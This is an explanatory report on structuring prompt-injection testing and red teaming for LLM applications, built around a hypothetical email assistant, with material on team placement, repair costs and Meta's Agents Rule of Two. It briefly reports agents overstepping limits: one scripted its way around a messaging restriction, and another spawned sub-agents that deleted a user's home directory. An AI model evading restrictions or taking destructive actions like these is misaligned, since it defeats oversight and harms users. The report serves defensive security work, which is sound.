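Something similar could easily happen to the email assistant. Suppose another team maintains the file-search tool, which ignores the permissions of the employee who is asking. The best fix would be in the tool itself, which the assistant's developers can't change. They could stop using the tool, but then employees would lose a feature they like. They could instead filter the results in their own code, but they would then have to maintain a second copy of the company's permission rules, and every other product that used the tool would still be exposed.

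The developer in the IBM case already knew about the flaw and was trying to deal with it, but another team controlled the code, and a course on secure programming wouldn't have changed that.

### How far the IBM interviews apply elsewhere

All the participants worked for one large company, and the researchers chose people who had already dealt with risks in their products. Developers in general probably know less about these risks. How the selection affected the other results is harder to predict. Someone who has tried to add a defence is more likely to know how much work it takes and who controls the component. Of these 35 participants, 22 (63%) found engineering work an obstacle, but that percentage is not a reliable estimate for all developers.

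The counts also depend on what came up in conversation, so a participant who didn't mention an obstacle may still have faced it. Three IBM employees coded the interviews, though they discussed the results with researchers outside the company. Participants may have been reluctant to criticise their employer.

The study is much better evidence that knowing about risks isn't enough. These developers knew about risks, had worked on them and were employed by a company with resources for governing AI, yet many lacked the time, incentive or control they needed.

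For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who built agents for software-engineering tasks such as writing and repairing code. Most worked at large technology companies. Some teams resisted safeguards that might make their agents less effective. One participant said, "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Participants also described serious failures. In one, an agent in live use spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another, an agent created several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

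### Knowledge, incentive and authority

Developers may fail to act on a risk because they don't understand it, have little reason to spend time on it, or have no power to remove it. Ignorance is more prominent in the older studies, and the other two causes are more prominent in the newer ones by Lee and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues. The people interviewed for both newer studies had direct experience of building agents, so the findings don't show that developers in general now understand the risks better.

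A manager can often find out what is missing by asking the email assistant's developers a few questions.

| Question | Worrying answer | What is missing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could a stranger's email make the assistant do? | "Nothing, it only reads the email." | Knowledge | Training, practice attacks and review by a specialist |
| When will you limit the sending function? | "After launch, if we have time." | Incentive | Time in the schedule and a condition for release |
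| Can you correct the file search? | "No, another team owns it." | Authority | An owner with the power to order the repair |

Developers who don't know about indirect prompt injection need training, but a short warning may not be enough. Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed still misunderstood the attacks after hearing a definition and several examples, and corrected their mistakes only during a detailed discussion. Security champions could arrange a demonstration on the team's own product, which would probably work better, especially for developers who doubt that anyone would attack it.

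Some gaps in knowledge are not the developers' fault. Thirteen of the IBM participants said that mature defences for agents didn't exist yet, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. Seventeen worried that their defences were inconsistent, often because they relied on language models. Where no reliable defence exists, training can't teach one, so the security team can help more by advising developers which of the agent's permissions to remove.

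More training might only make a developer feel guilty if they already understand the attack but have a launch date to meet. Managers can help instead by setting aside time for the repair and making it a condition of release. Outside pressure can work too. Eleven IBM participants gave priority to risks that could lead to legal or financial penalties, and nine to risks that mattered to clients or to current business goals. Lee and colleagues also suggest stories that help developers imagine the people a product might harm, but they accept that these will work only if managers treat reducing risk as being as important as commercial goals.

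It also helps to make the safe choice easier. Several practitioners in the 2023 interviews wanted defences built into the libraries and cloud services they already used. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, about four in five respondents said it was effective to enforce the most important restrictions outside the prompt, for example by intercepting an agent's requests to use tools. A company could build this protection into the approved components it gives its product teams.

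When developers lack the authority to make a repair, someone must give it to them or act for them. A responsibility matrix can record who owns the file-search tool, but the owner may still have other priorities, as the IBM developer discovered. The company could let the assistant's developers change the tool themselves, subject to the owner's review, or name a manager above both teams who can order the repair and move other work to make room for it. Until the tool is repaired, the assistant's developers need permission to disconnect it, even if that makes the product less useful.

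## Should testers work beside the builders or apart from them?

If the company hires someone to attack the email assistant and seats them with its developers, the tester can ask how file search checks permissions and get an answer in a minute. When an attack works, the developer who wrote the code may be able to fix the flaw the same afternoon. A tester in another department or company has to work out much of the design from the outside, then write a report and wait for a fix.

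But a tester who sits with the developers picks up their assumptions. If everybody on the team believes a summary can't leak data, the tester may never try to make one leak. The tester may also share a manager with the developers, and that manager may not welcome news of a serious flaw a week before launch.

Testers can be close to the design without being close to the people who want to launch the product. A company could show its testers all the code and still have them report to the head of security. The evidence comes mostly from interviews with people whose jobs differed in both respects, so little of it shows the effect of each one separately.

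### Red teamers who arrived late

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They included red teamers and engineers at technology companies, two testers from outsourcing firms, five university researchers and a product manager. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Most of their work concerned harmful content, such as racial bias or false news.

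In 11 accounts, red teaming began after developers had built the software, and in four it began just before public release. Fixing a flaw in the basic design at that stage can be expensive and delay the launch. Ren and colleagues found that organisations often resisted such findings.

One of the outsourced testers described a test in which the pressure seemed to be there from the start. On the fifth day, the tester's boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. The blue team defends the system, and in these companies its members were often the developers who had built it.

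The other outsourced tester had worked on weather-prediction software. The red team got into the system behind it and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. It also made the software report invented disasters, with some entertaining details. The managers at first thought these reports might attract attention on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the testers to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. The defenders could not repair the weakness, which lay in the system's architecture.

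Red teams were also small and junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. The same tester reported the boss's hint, though Ren and colleagues don't say whether it came from this project. Another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a fault in a senior engineer's design is poorly placed to insist on it.

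The two people who described the clearest pressure worked for outside firms. An outside firm usually wants its client to hire it again, so its testers can face pressure even though, unlike employees, they don't depend on the people they criticise for promotion. These two cases are enough to show that hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee frank reports, but not how often the wish to be rehired matters.

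### Who writes the testers' instructions

Some participants tested only what a regulator might check. A red teamer at a large social-media platform worked on a team of four, and each member watched for a different set of keywords in AI-written comments. The team discussed only those keywords and had no broader goal. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them.

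An engineer at an e-commerce company said such limits exist because the company expected regulators to single out only the worst offender, so it aimed to be the second-least compliant. The engineer thought making the product any safer than that would spoil it for customers. Ren and colleagues call this pattern "organizational mediocracy".

Moving the testers to a separate team wouldn't help much here. Who writes their instructions matters more, because a separate team can receive a list of keywords just as easily as an embedded one.

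Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much instructions can change the results. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had given to human red teamers and rewrote them into 45 versions, which named different harms and described them more or less precisely. The same AI attacker, using the same method, then used each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 in all.

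Very general and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples tended to produce more successes, while those that explicitly defined the harm tended to produce fewer. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so human testers may not respond to instructions in the same way. Many successful attacks can also exploit the same few weaknesses.

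A product manager who writes the instructions for an outside testing firm can decide which weaknesses it will look for. If the manager asks only for "jailbreaks of the chat window", nobody will test what happens when the application reads a stranger's email. The company could instead let the testers write their own plan, subject to rules about what they must not damage. OpenAI, for example, describes outside teams applying their own methods to early versions of its models.

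### Testers who know the defences

Ren and colleagues also found that familiarity could narrow what testers tried. One university researcher said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults in that training, and that they fall into the defenders' "defense trap" and become less creative. This is an informed opinion about other people's work, since the researcher wasn't an employee testing a colleague's product.

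A manager can also narrow the search. The expert who tested the government chatbot recalled being told to use their imagination, because the engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. That assumption is risky because a tester who tries only new attacks will miss old ones that still work. NVIDIA's red team, for example, kept finding applications vulnerable to the well-known trick with links and images.

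When defenders see the list of planned attacks early, they may strengthen the system against only those attacks. The test then makes the system look more secure than it is.

In several of the organisations, the same people attacked the system and worked on its defence. One safety researcher studied new threats, simulated attacks, wrote up the results and suggested improvements to the relevant departments. Microsoft separates finding weaknesses from fixing them much more strictly. A combined role saves time, but people who have suggested a fix may be too quick to accept that it works.

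One company got fresh ideas by recruiting particularly aggressive users of its products to join the professional red teamers. Specialists from other fields were a less reliable substitute for users. A team building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists but had to shorten their standard questionnaires, which confused or annoyed people when an AI delivered them.

### How much of this applies to security

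Ren and colleagues interviewed only seventeen people, many recruited through earlier participants, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. All seventeen worked in China, where lists of forbidden terms are probably a larger part of testing than in many other countries. The researchers also didn't count how many weaknesses testers found when they worked beside the builders or apart from them, so the interviews can't establish which arrangement finds more.

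Their focus on content also matters, because a product manager can argue that a rude answer is harmless but will find it harder to say that about a stranger reading the company's contracts. Resistance might therefore be weaker when a tester reports a security flaw. But the weather software had such a flaw, and the testers who found it met some of the strongest resistance in the study. Managers objected to the disruption, and a security flaw can disrupt a launch as much as a biased answer can.

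The narrowing of imagination seems likely to carry over. Suppose the email assistant's developers are proud of a filter that removes known injection phrases. A tester who hears about the filter every day may spend a week trying to get past it and never look at how the employee's screen loads images. Yet a tester who can read the code may notice in minutes that file search ignores permissions. Knowing the design can help testers choose targets, but it can hinder them if they let it limit where they look.

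### Testers with no product to test

Academic researchers often work further from a product than any company's red team. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had created or reused public red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The researchers excluded projects about security exploits when recruiting, so the findings apply even less directly to security than those of the study in China.

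Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts. They judged their work largely by how often attacks succeeded and how much of that range of prompts they had covered. Nineteen tested only single exchanges, in which the model answers one message, although some harmful behaviour appears only over a longer conversation. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

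Ten participants had reused existing datasets, and so had also adopted the original creators' ideas of what counts as harm. One of them found that BeaverTails, a popular dataset, contained more than 100 harmful actions, but most were the same action in different words. Another participant started from the product instead, saying, "The first consideration to make is what is the application?" and giving an insurance company's customer-service agent as an example.

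Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tended to overlook who uses a model, in what setting and in what kind of conversation. A collection of general prompts could show that the model behind the email assistant refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but not whether a stranger's email would make the assistant search the company's files.

Distance from the builders may not be the only cause. A PhD student who wants to publish a new method has good reason to test it on the prompts earlier researchers used, so that others can compare the results. A security firm with a paying client would have less reason to do so. The study is therefore better evidence of what testers miss when they have no particular product in mind than of what outside firms miss.

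Outsiders who depend on a company's permission can also lose access in the middle of a test. OpenAI cut off one participant's laboratory from the models it was studying after flagging its use of them, because the research involved generating harmful content.

### The argument for mixed teams

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that companies concentrate too much on breaking finished models. They want red teaming to begin when somebody first proposes a product and to continue until the company retires it. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. Later, it would examine the design, data, development process, launch and maintenance.

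No single kind of specialist could do all this, so they propose mixed teams. Technical staff would look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the product's field for likely effects on users. A dedicated blue team would work with the red team throughout. They want everyone to discuss mistakes without assigning blame, which might ease some of the hostility that the red teamers in China described.

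Majumdar and colleagues argue from experience in other fields and present no new data. They acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, partly because the same model can behave differently from one attempt to the next.

Majumdar and colleagues' history of red teaming also gives a reason for caution about placing testers beside builders. Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions after analysts failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War in 1973, and the US Department of Defense established formal red teams after the attacks of September 2001. Both wanted people who would disagree with a group that had become too sure of itself. A red teamer who attends every design meeting for two years may come to share the group's assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues don't explain how to prevent this, but a company could bring in a reviewer who attended none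 of the meetings.

### Purple teaming

The European Central Bank's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022) describes purple teaming as a joint activity in which a red team simulates a cyberattack and a blue team defends, so that the defenders learn their strengths and weaknesses. TIBER-EU is a European framework for testing banks and other financial institutions with attacks based on intelligence about real threats. By August 2022, institutions had completed more than 75 of these tests.

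The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) places the main purple-teaming exercise in the closing phase, after the attack. The teams may cooperate during the attack only as a last resort, when the test would otherwise end early. The group that manages the test within the institution must propose this, and the test manager must agree.

This order lets the institution learn during the attack whether its defenders notice an intruder nobody warned them about. Afterwards, the two teams can replay the attack and discuss what else each might have done. In the Dutch version of the framework, an outside red team works with the institution's own defenders, and the results of their sessions form the basis of the repair plan, according to TIBER-NL's *Purple Teaming Guide*. Google's red team similarly reviews its exercises with the defenders.

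The red team could spend two weeks sending the email assistant messages with hidden instructions, without telling the security engineers on duty. Both teams would then meet with the developers and replay each message. The security engineers would look for traces of the attack in the logs, the developers would try removing a permission, and the red team would attack again within minutes. The developers need to be there because many weaknesses in an LLM application require a change to the product, whereas bank defenders mainly detect and stop intruders.

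"Purple teaming" also has other meanings. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (2021) proposed a separate purple team that would work with attackers and defenders to keep models robust. In *PIPETTE* (2026), purple teaming means training a model on the prompt injections that an automated attacker has found. A company that buys "purple teaming" should ask whether it is paying for a joint exercise or for further model training.

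Nobody appears to have published a measured comparison of purple teams with separate teams of attackers and defenders. The banks' experience shows that institutions can organise joint exercises, but not that these exercises remove more weaknesses than a good written report would. A fair experiment would give both kinds of team similar applications and the same number of hours, then have a third team attack the repaired applications. Without the third team, attackers and defenders who had worked closely together might agree too readily that a repair was sufficient.

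### Embedded, central and outside testers

A company can embed a tester in the product team, use a central red team, hire an outside firm or move testers between these positions. The entries below describe typical arrangements, not measured results.

| | Embedded tester | Central red team | Outside firm | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, meetings and developers every day | Usually good, but the team has to learn each product | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes only the running product | Full access during each placement |
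| Independence | Weak if the product manager decides the tester's pay | Stronger, though the team shares an employer with the developers | No career inside the company, but perhaps a wish for more work | Better if the tester leaves before adopting the team's assumptions |
| Reporting line | Often the product manager | Head of the red team or of security | Whoever signs the contract | The manager of the tester's permanent team |
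| Speed | Hours or days | Days or weeks, depending on the queue | Often weeks, including the contract | Slow at first, then fast |

The accounts from China suggest that embedded testers can handle both attack and repair in one job, but that familiarity may make them less inventive. The main evidence on central teams is still Microsoft's case studies. No study cited here compares the same testers before and after a rotation, so the case for rotating testers rests on reasoning.

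The evidence on outside testers is growing because some AI developers now let them work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it was giving staff from the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that there are six METR evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

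In return for this much access, testers may have to give up some control over what they publish. For its assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could remove any non-public information from the published report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers can't check that evidence, but they know it is missing because METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

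Access doesn't make an evaluator independent either. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. This opinion piece predates the October announcement, but its point about withdrawal is hard to answer while the company being assessed controls the access.

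OpenAI has tried shorter placements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four outside organisations and sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. One of the four, Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

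Another of the four, Apollo Research, argues that outsiders who see only the final version of a model arrive too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside the developer before release, and that many risks depend on the developer's procedures as well as the model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it was seeking to become an embedded evaluator when it published the article.

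All these arrangements concern companies that train the most advanced models, and the evaluators study much more than prompt injection. A firm with an email assistant doesn't need six people on site, but it can copy some of the terms. Its contract with outside testers could give them the code and the threat model, guarantee their access until they finish, and require them to send the report to the head of security before the product manager sees it. The testers would then know the design almost as well as an embedded colleague, without answering to the product manager, whose launch they might delay.

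Rotating testers within the company could achieve something similar. A member of the central red team might spend three months with the email assistant's developers and then move to another product, while the head of the red team continued to write the tester's appraisal. The developers would lose their tester just as that person had learned the system, which is a drawback when specialists are scarce. But the replacement would not know which parts of the assistant everyone else considered safe, and so might test those too.

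## Does finding a weakness early make it cheaper to remove?

Supporters of all three approaches want somebody to look for weaknesses early, partly because they expect early repairs to cost less. In SE Radio's *Matthew Adams on AI Threat Modeling and Stride GPT* (2024), Adams, the head of security enablement at the bank Citi, gives the example of the UK's smart meter programme. Millions of the devices were going into people's homes, so a bad design decision could have cost billions of pounds to correct.

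An email assistant runs on a few servers, and its developers can change it in an afternoon. The smart meters are therefore a poor guide to how much the assistant's developers would save by finding a weakness early.

### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, state that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" to an earlier version of the claim. The ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems, and good architecture could reduce it even in large systems by confining most repairs to small modules. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, quotes a range of 50 to 200 times for mistakes in requirements, from a 1988 paper that Boehm co-wrote. McConnell says this is because one sentence in the requirements can lead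 to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions, all of which may have to change if the mistake is corrected late.

The explanation is plausible, but the data behind the figures are old and hard to check. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation they found to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works. Boehm had first reported the effect in 1976, when programmers still used punch cards. His book drew on large systems at four companies in the 1970s. None of the four sources published its data points, and two didn't make clear whether "cost" meant working time or money.

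Another popular set of figures puts the relative cost of a repair at 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Writers often credit these figures to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Bossavit, in *Rubric*, found that the textbook author who popularised them had cited course notes from 1981, and that the institute was a training unit, not a research body. Any project data behind the figures, if they ever existed, would date from 1981 or earlier.

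Writers on security then borrowed these ratios. *Integration of Security Modules in Software Development Lifecycle Phases* (2020) puts the cost of a defect found in testing at 15 times that of one found in design, and the cost of one found in maintenance at seven times that of one found in testing. In *Finally, a Real Return on Security Spending*, Berinato describes an early attempt to calculate what companies gain from building security into software. The researchers had data from nearly 100 companies but found little earlier research on security flaws, so they assumed that a security bug was no different from any other bug. They based their result partly on a 1981 finding about ordinary bugs, that a dollar spent on a repair during design saves $99 later.

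### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on projects run by 45 organisations in six countries between 2006 and 2014. The products included banking systems, web shops and medical devices. The median team had six people, and the median project lasted about two months.

All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers record their working time in minutes and the stages at which each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time a team spent on each review or test by the number of defects removed, so the results include the time spent finding defects as well as fixing them. The table gives the median number of minutes per defect.

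| Stage at which the mistake was made | Removed in the first review | Removed in unit testing | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of the differences in this table was statistically significant. The only significant increase was for mistakes made during planning, which took 8 minutes to remove in a review of the requirements and 24 in unit testing. The most time-consuming defects didn't show a hundredfold increase either. For mistakes in requirements, 90% of repairs took no more than 42 minutes in the first review and no more than 126 in system testing.

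This is strong evidence against a universal hundredfold rule, but weaker evidence that delay adds no effort. Repair times varied so much that a real doubling could have been statistically insignificant. The researchers didn't separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the repairs only changed documentation. Their records also stop before delivery, when repairs are supposed to take the most effort. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases before delivery too, including a 40-fold rise by acceptance testing in one widely copied chart. An increase of that size should have been visible in their own data.

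All 171 projects used a careful process that removed 44% of defects before coding began. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the process. Menzies and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to teams that work differently. They conclude that delay doesn't always make repairs much more expensive, and suggest that modern tools and methods may have reduced the effect.

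*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021), Never Work in Theory's review of the study, reports that all four undergraduate textbooks the reviewer checked still taught the old belief that costs rise exponentially.

Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods for designing software, is less ready to give up the belief. Wayne objects in the newsletter *Computer Things* (2021) that the projects all used one heavyweight process and that researchers can't agree on what counts as a defect, which in some studies may be a misspelled word. Wayne also cites an analysis of bugs that took six days or more to fix, which included features that interfered with each other and poor performance across a whole system. Such problems are easier to catch in a design than in finished code. Wayne, who had not vetted all the papers, tentatively concludes that design problems are the ones that become expensive.

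Menzies and colleagues accept that a bad early decision about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to reverse. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since a company could save very little by catching a coding mistake early but a great deal by catching a bad design early.

### Data on security flaws

The largest dataset on security flaws comes from two web browsers. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected security reports for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. They compared flaws in stable releases, which ordinary people use, with flaws that affected only development releases, which are used mainly by testers.

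| Browser | Mean days to patch a flaw in a stable release | Mean days to patch a flaw only in development releases |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 81 | 12 |
| Firefox | 74 | 103 |

The two browsers have opposite results. The figures also measure the time between the first report and the patch, so a flaw that took an hour to fix could count as 80 days if it waited in a queue. They can't show whether late repairs take more work.

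They do show how long users of a stable release may be exposed. In both browsers, a second person independently reported about 9% of the flaws in stable releases, and an attacker could presumably have found some of them too. A company therefore has good reason to make a repair before launch, even if it would take an hour at any stage.

A late patch may also be incomplete. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examined incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel. Developers usually took 50 to 200 days to discover the remaining fault. In one case, a spelling error in a fix went unnoticed for 1,564 days and caused a data leak. The study covers only incomplete fixes, so it can't show how often fixes are incomplete or whether early ones are more reliable.

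Many practitioners favour early security work without data showing that it saves money. For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 specialists from 12 companies in Germany. One software architect said that adding security later "simply does not work". But cost was the organisational problem that participants raised most often, so believing in early work may not be enough to get it funded.

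### Why a late change to the prompt isn't enough

None of these studies covers LLM applications, but there is a separate argument about them. Suppose testers find, a week before launch, that a stranger's email can make the assistant search for contracts and send them out. The quickest fix is to tell the model in the system prompt to ignore instructions in emails. This may stop many attacks, but models don't reliably obey such instructions, and the assistant would still be able to search for contracts and send them out.

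The repair might even pass a short test. Deep and colleagues tried four defences that depended on the wording or layout of the prompt, against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. None collapsed completely in 25 rounds of attack, but longer campaigns broke all of them in fewer than 300. The attacker was trying to extract secrets from the system prompt, so the exact numbers don't apply to stolen contracts. But the results suggest that a test squeezed into the last week before launch can make a weak repair look sound.

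A more reliable repair limits what the assistant can do. The developers could disconnect the sending function in minutes, so the code change may take as little work as Menzies and colleagues' data would suggest. But the company may already have promised the function to its employees and built other features that depend on it. To keep it, the developers would have to add a screen for employees to approve each message, keep a record of those approvals, and retest everything. Making the same decision from a design diagram, before anyone has written the code, may take an hour.

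This resembles the exception that Menzies and colleagues make for basic architecture. The argument rests on how the systems work, and nobody seems to have measured the costs. Even without an exact cost ratio, a company should decide which permissions to combine before it builds features on them.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple way to make that decision. It applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

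- [A] It can process untrustworthy input.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

To steal data, an attacker needs A to get the injection in, B to reach something valuable and C to get it out. If a task requires all three, Meta wants the agent's actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

The assistant that summarises mail, searches files and sends messages has all three. The company can remove any one of them, with different results.

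| Property to limit | Design of the email assistant | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only messages from approved senders | Summaries of mail from new customers and other strangers |
| B | It works in a test mailbox that contains no real data | Almost everything employees want it for |
| C | It sends messages only to approved recipients, or after an employee has checked the draft | Some speed and convenience |

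Limiting C is probably the best choice. The first design excludes much of the mail that employees need help with, and it could still fail if an attacker took over an approved sender's account.

The team has to interpret C broadly. Even a version of the assistant that only displays summaries can have C as well as A and B, because it can communicate externally if its summaries can load outside images, as the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot showed. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the developers prevent this by letting the agent visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. The email assistant's developers could apply the same restriction to images and links, which would close the gap in their earlier threat model.

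The rule applies to each session, so the company can also divide the work between sessions. One session could summarise a stranger's email but not send anything. A second, starting with an empty prompt, could search files and send messages but never read outside mail. The developers would have to keep the first session's summary out of the second, because it might contain the stranger's instructions.

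Meta's rule is more permissive than the principle from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which says a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that principle, an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to see the employee's other mail. Meta would allow the assistant to see it as long as no data could get out. An assistant can be more useful under Meta's rule, but security then depends on blocking every way for data to leave.

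Meta says the rule leaves other problems unsolved. An employee may approve a message without reading it, and an injection can still put false information into a summary. Human approval works badly for agents that run in the background. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical products and gives no figures on how many attacks the rule prevents. Developers should still give the assistant as few permissions as possible, as they would with any software.

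Limiting the assistant's properties doesn't determine who may ask it to do what. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. OpenAI wants security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. For the email assistant, the design might specify that it can never search one employee's mailbox at another's request, even though the application's account can open both.

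### Why early test results go out of date

The strongest reason for testing late is that an early version may differ from the one the company releases. Before launch, the provider may replace the model, the developers may rewrite the system prompt and a manager may ask for another tool. The tests on the mock ticket site showed that changing the model alone can expose a flaw. A team that attacked its prototype in March, found nothing and changed models in May would know very little about the assistant it launched in June.

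Some early results stay useful longer than others. If a model resists 50 injected emails, that result applies only to that model with that prompt and those tools, though the team can send the same emails to each new version. A finding that file search ignores employees' permissions remains true until somebody changes the file search.

A design review can also go out of date, though more slowly than an attack on a prototype. Adams told SE Radio that many organisations create a threat model only once, when they start a system, because they lack the time and staff to repeat it. Ideally, they would revisit it after even quite small changes, perhaps briefly each time a developer adds code. One manager in the German interviews similarly described security as something a company has to keep developing and can't complete in one huge effort.

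Teams can also waste early work, for example if developers spend days securing the sending function and the company drops it before launch. This is a reason to settle the main permissions early and leave detailed testing until the features are reasonably stable, but it doesn't justify leaving all attack testing until the end, as several of the companies in the Chinese interviews did.

### When a review pays for itself

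Heitzenrater and Simpson, who study the economics of secure software, mention anecdotal evidence that companies are slow to adopt secure development because they can't demonstrate a return. Adams thinks threat-modelling expertise is too expensive for most organisations to review every system they have. A company therefore needs some way of choosing which designs to review.

Let *p* be the chance that a design contains a particular serious flaw, and *q* the chance that a review would catch the flaw if it were there. Without a review, the company pays the late cost of repair whenever the flaw is present. With one, it pays the early cost when the review catches the flaw and the late cost when the review misses it. The review pays for itself if

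*p* × *q* × (late cost − early cost) > cost of the review.

As an invented example, suppose that *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0.5, an early repair takes 5 days of work and the review takes 2 days.

| | Flaw that forces a redesign | Flaw in one function |
|---|---|---|
| Late cost | 40 days | 10 days |
| Early cost | 5 days | 5 days |
| Average saving before the cost of the review | 0.3 × 0.5 × 35 = 5.25 days | 0.3 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.75 days |
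| Average result after a 2-day review | Gain of 3.25 days | Loss of 1.25 days |

With these figures, the review breaks even when a late repair takes about 18 days, which is less than four times as long as an early one and far short of a hundredfold increase. But if late repairs take about as long as early ones, as they did for most defects in the 171 projects, no review can make up for the time it takes through quicker repairs alone.

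The company can also adjust the calculation for features that may never launch. If there were an even chance that it would drop the sending function before launch, the average time needed for a late fix would fall from 40 days to 20. The review would then save 0.3 × 0.5 × 15 = 2.25 days, only slightly more than the review itself takes.

Nobody will know *p* and *q* precisely, though records of past reviews can help estimate them roughly. The example also leaves out the damage an attacker could do before anyone found the flaw. For an assistant with access to confidential contracts, that damage could easily exceed the cost of any repair and justify a review that saved no working time. For a tool that suggests names for meeting rooms, the company could reasonably skip the review.

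### Which activity suits which stage

The team should start with decisions expensive to reverse, and test the model's behaviour once it has a version close to the one people will use.

| Stage | Activity | Example for the email assistant | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the developers write the code | Design review | Decide whether one session may read outside mail, search files and send messages | When the team adds a function, a data source or a new way for data to leave |
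| First working version | Short attack on the prototype | Find out whether the screen loads images from addresses the model has written | When the developers rebuild a main part |
| Shortly before release | Full test of the exact version the company will launch | Send many injected emails and record how often each one works | Before each major release |
| After release | Retest after each change | Send the saved emails to the provider's new model | Whenever the model, system prompt or tools change |

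The attack on the prototype can be brief because it mainly checks the design. In an hour, a tester may find a way for data to leave the application that is missing from the developers' diagram. The testers shouldn't spend weeks measuring how often the prototype's model obeys hidden instructions, since the developers may replace that model before launch.

The amount of retesting should depend on the change. After a small edit to the system prompt, the developers might only resend the saved emails. A new model may resist all of those but fail against different wording, so the testers should also write new attacks for it. If the developers add a tool that posts to the company's public website, data has another way to leave, so the team should go back to the design review before testing any prompts.

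## How much testing can be left to automated tools?

Somebody has to resend the saved emails whenever the model, the system prompt or a tool changes. This would soon bore a person, but a program can send thousands of messages overnight. If programs could also discover most new weaknesses, product teams would need specialists much less.

### How an automated test works

An automated red-teaming tool has four parts:

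- a collection of attack prompts to start from
- a program that varies them, for example by translating, encoding or rewording them
- a connection to the target, which may be a model or a whole application
- a scorer, which judges whether each attack worked.

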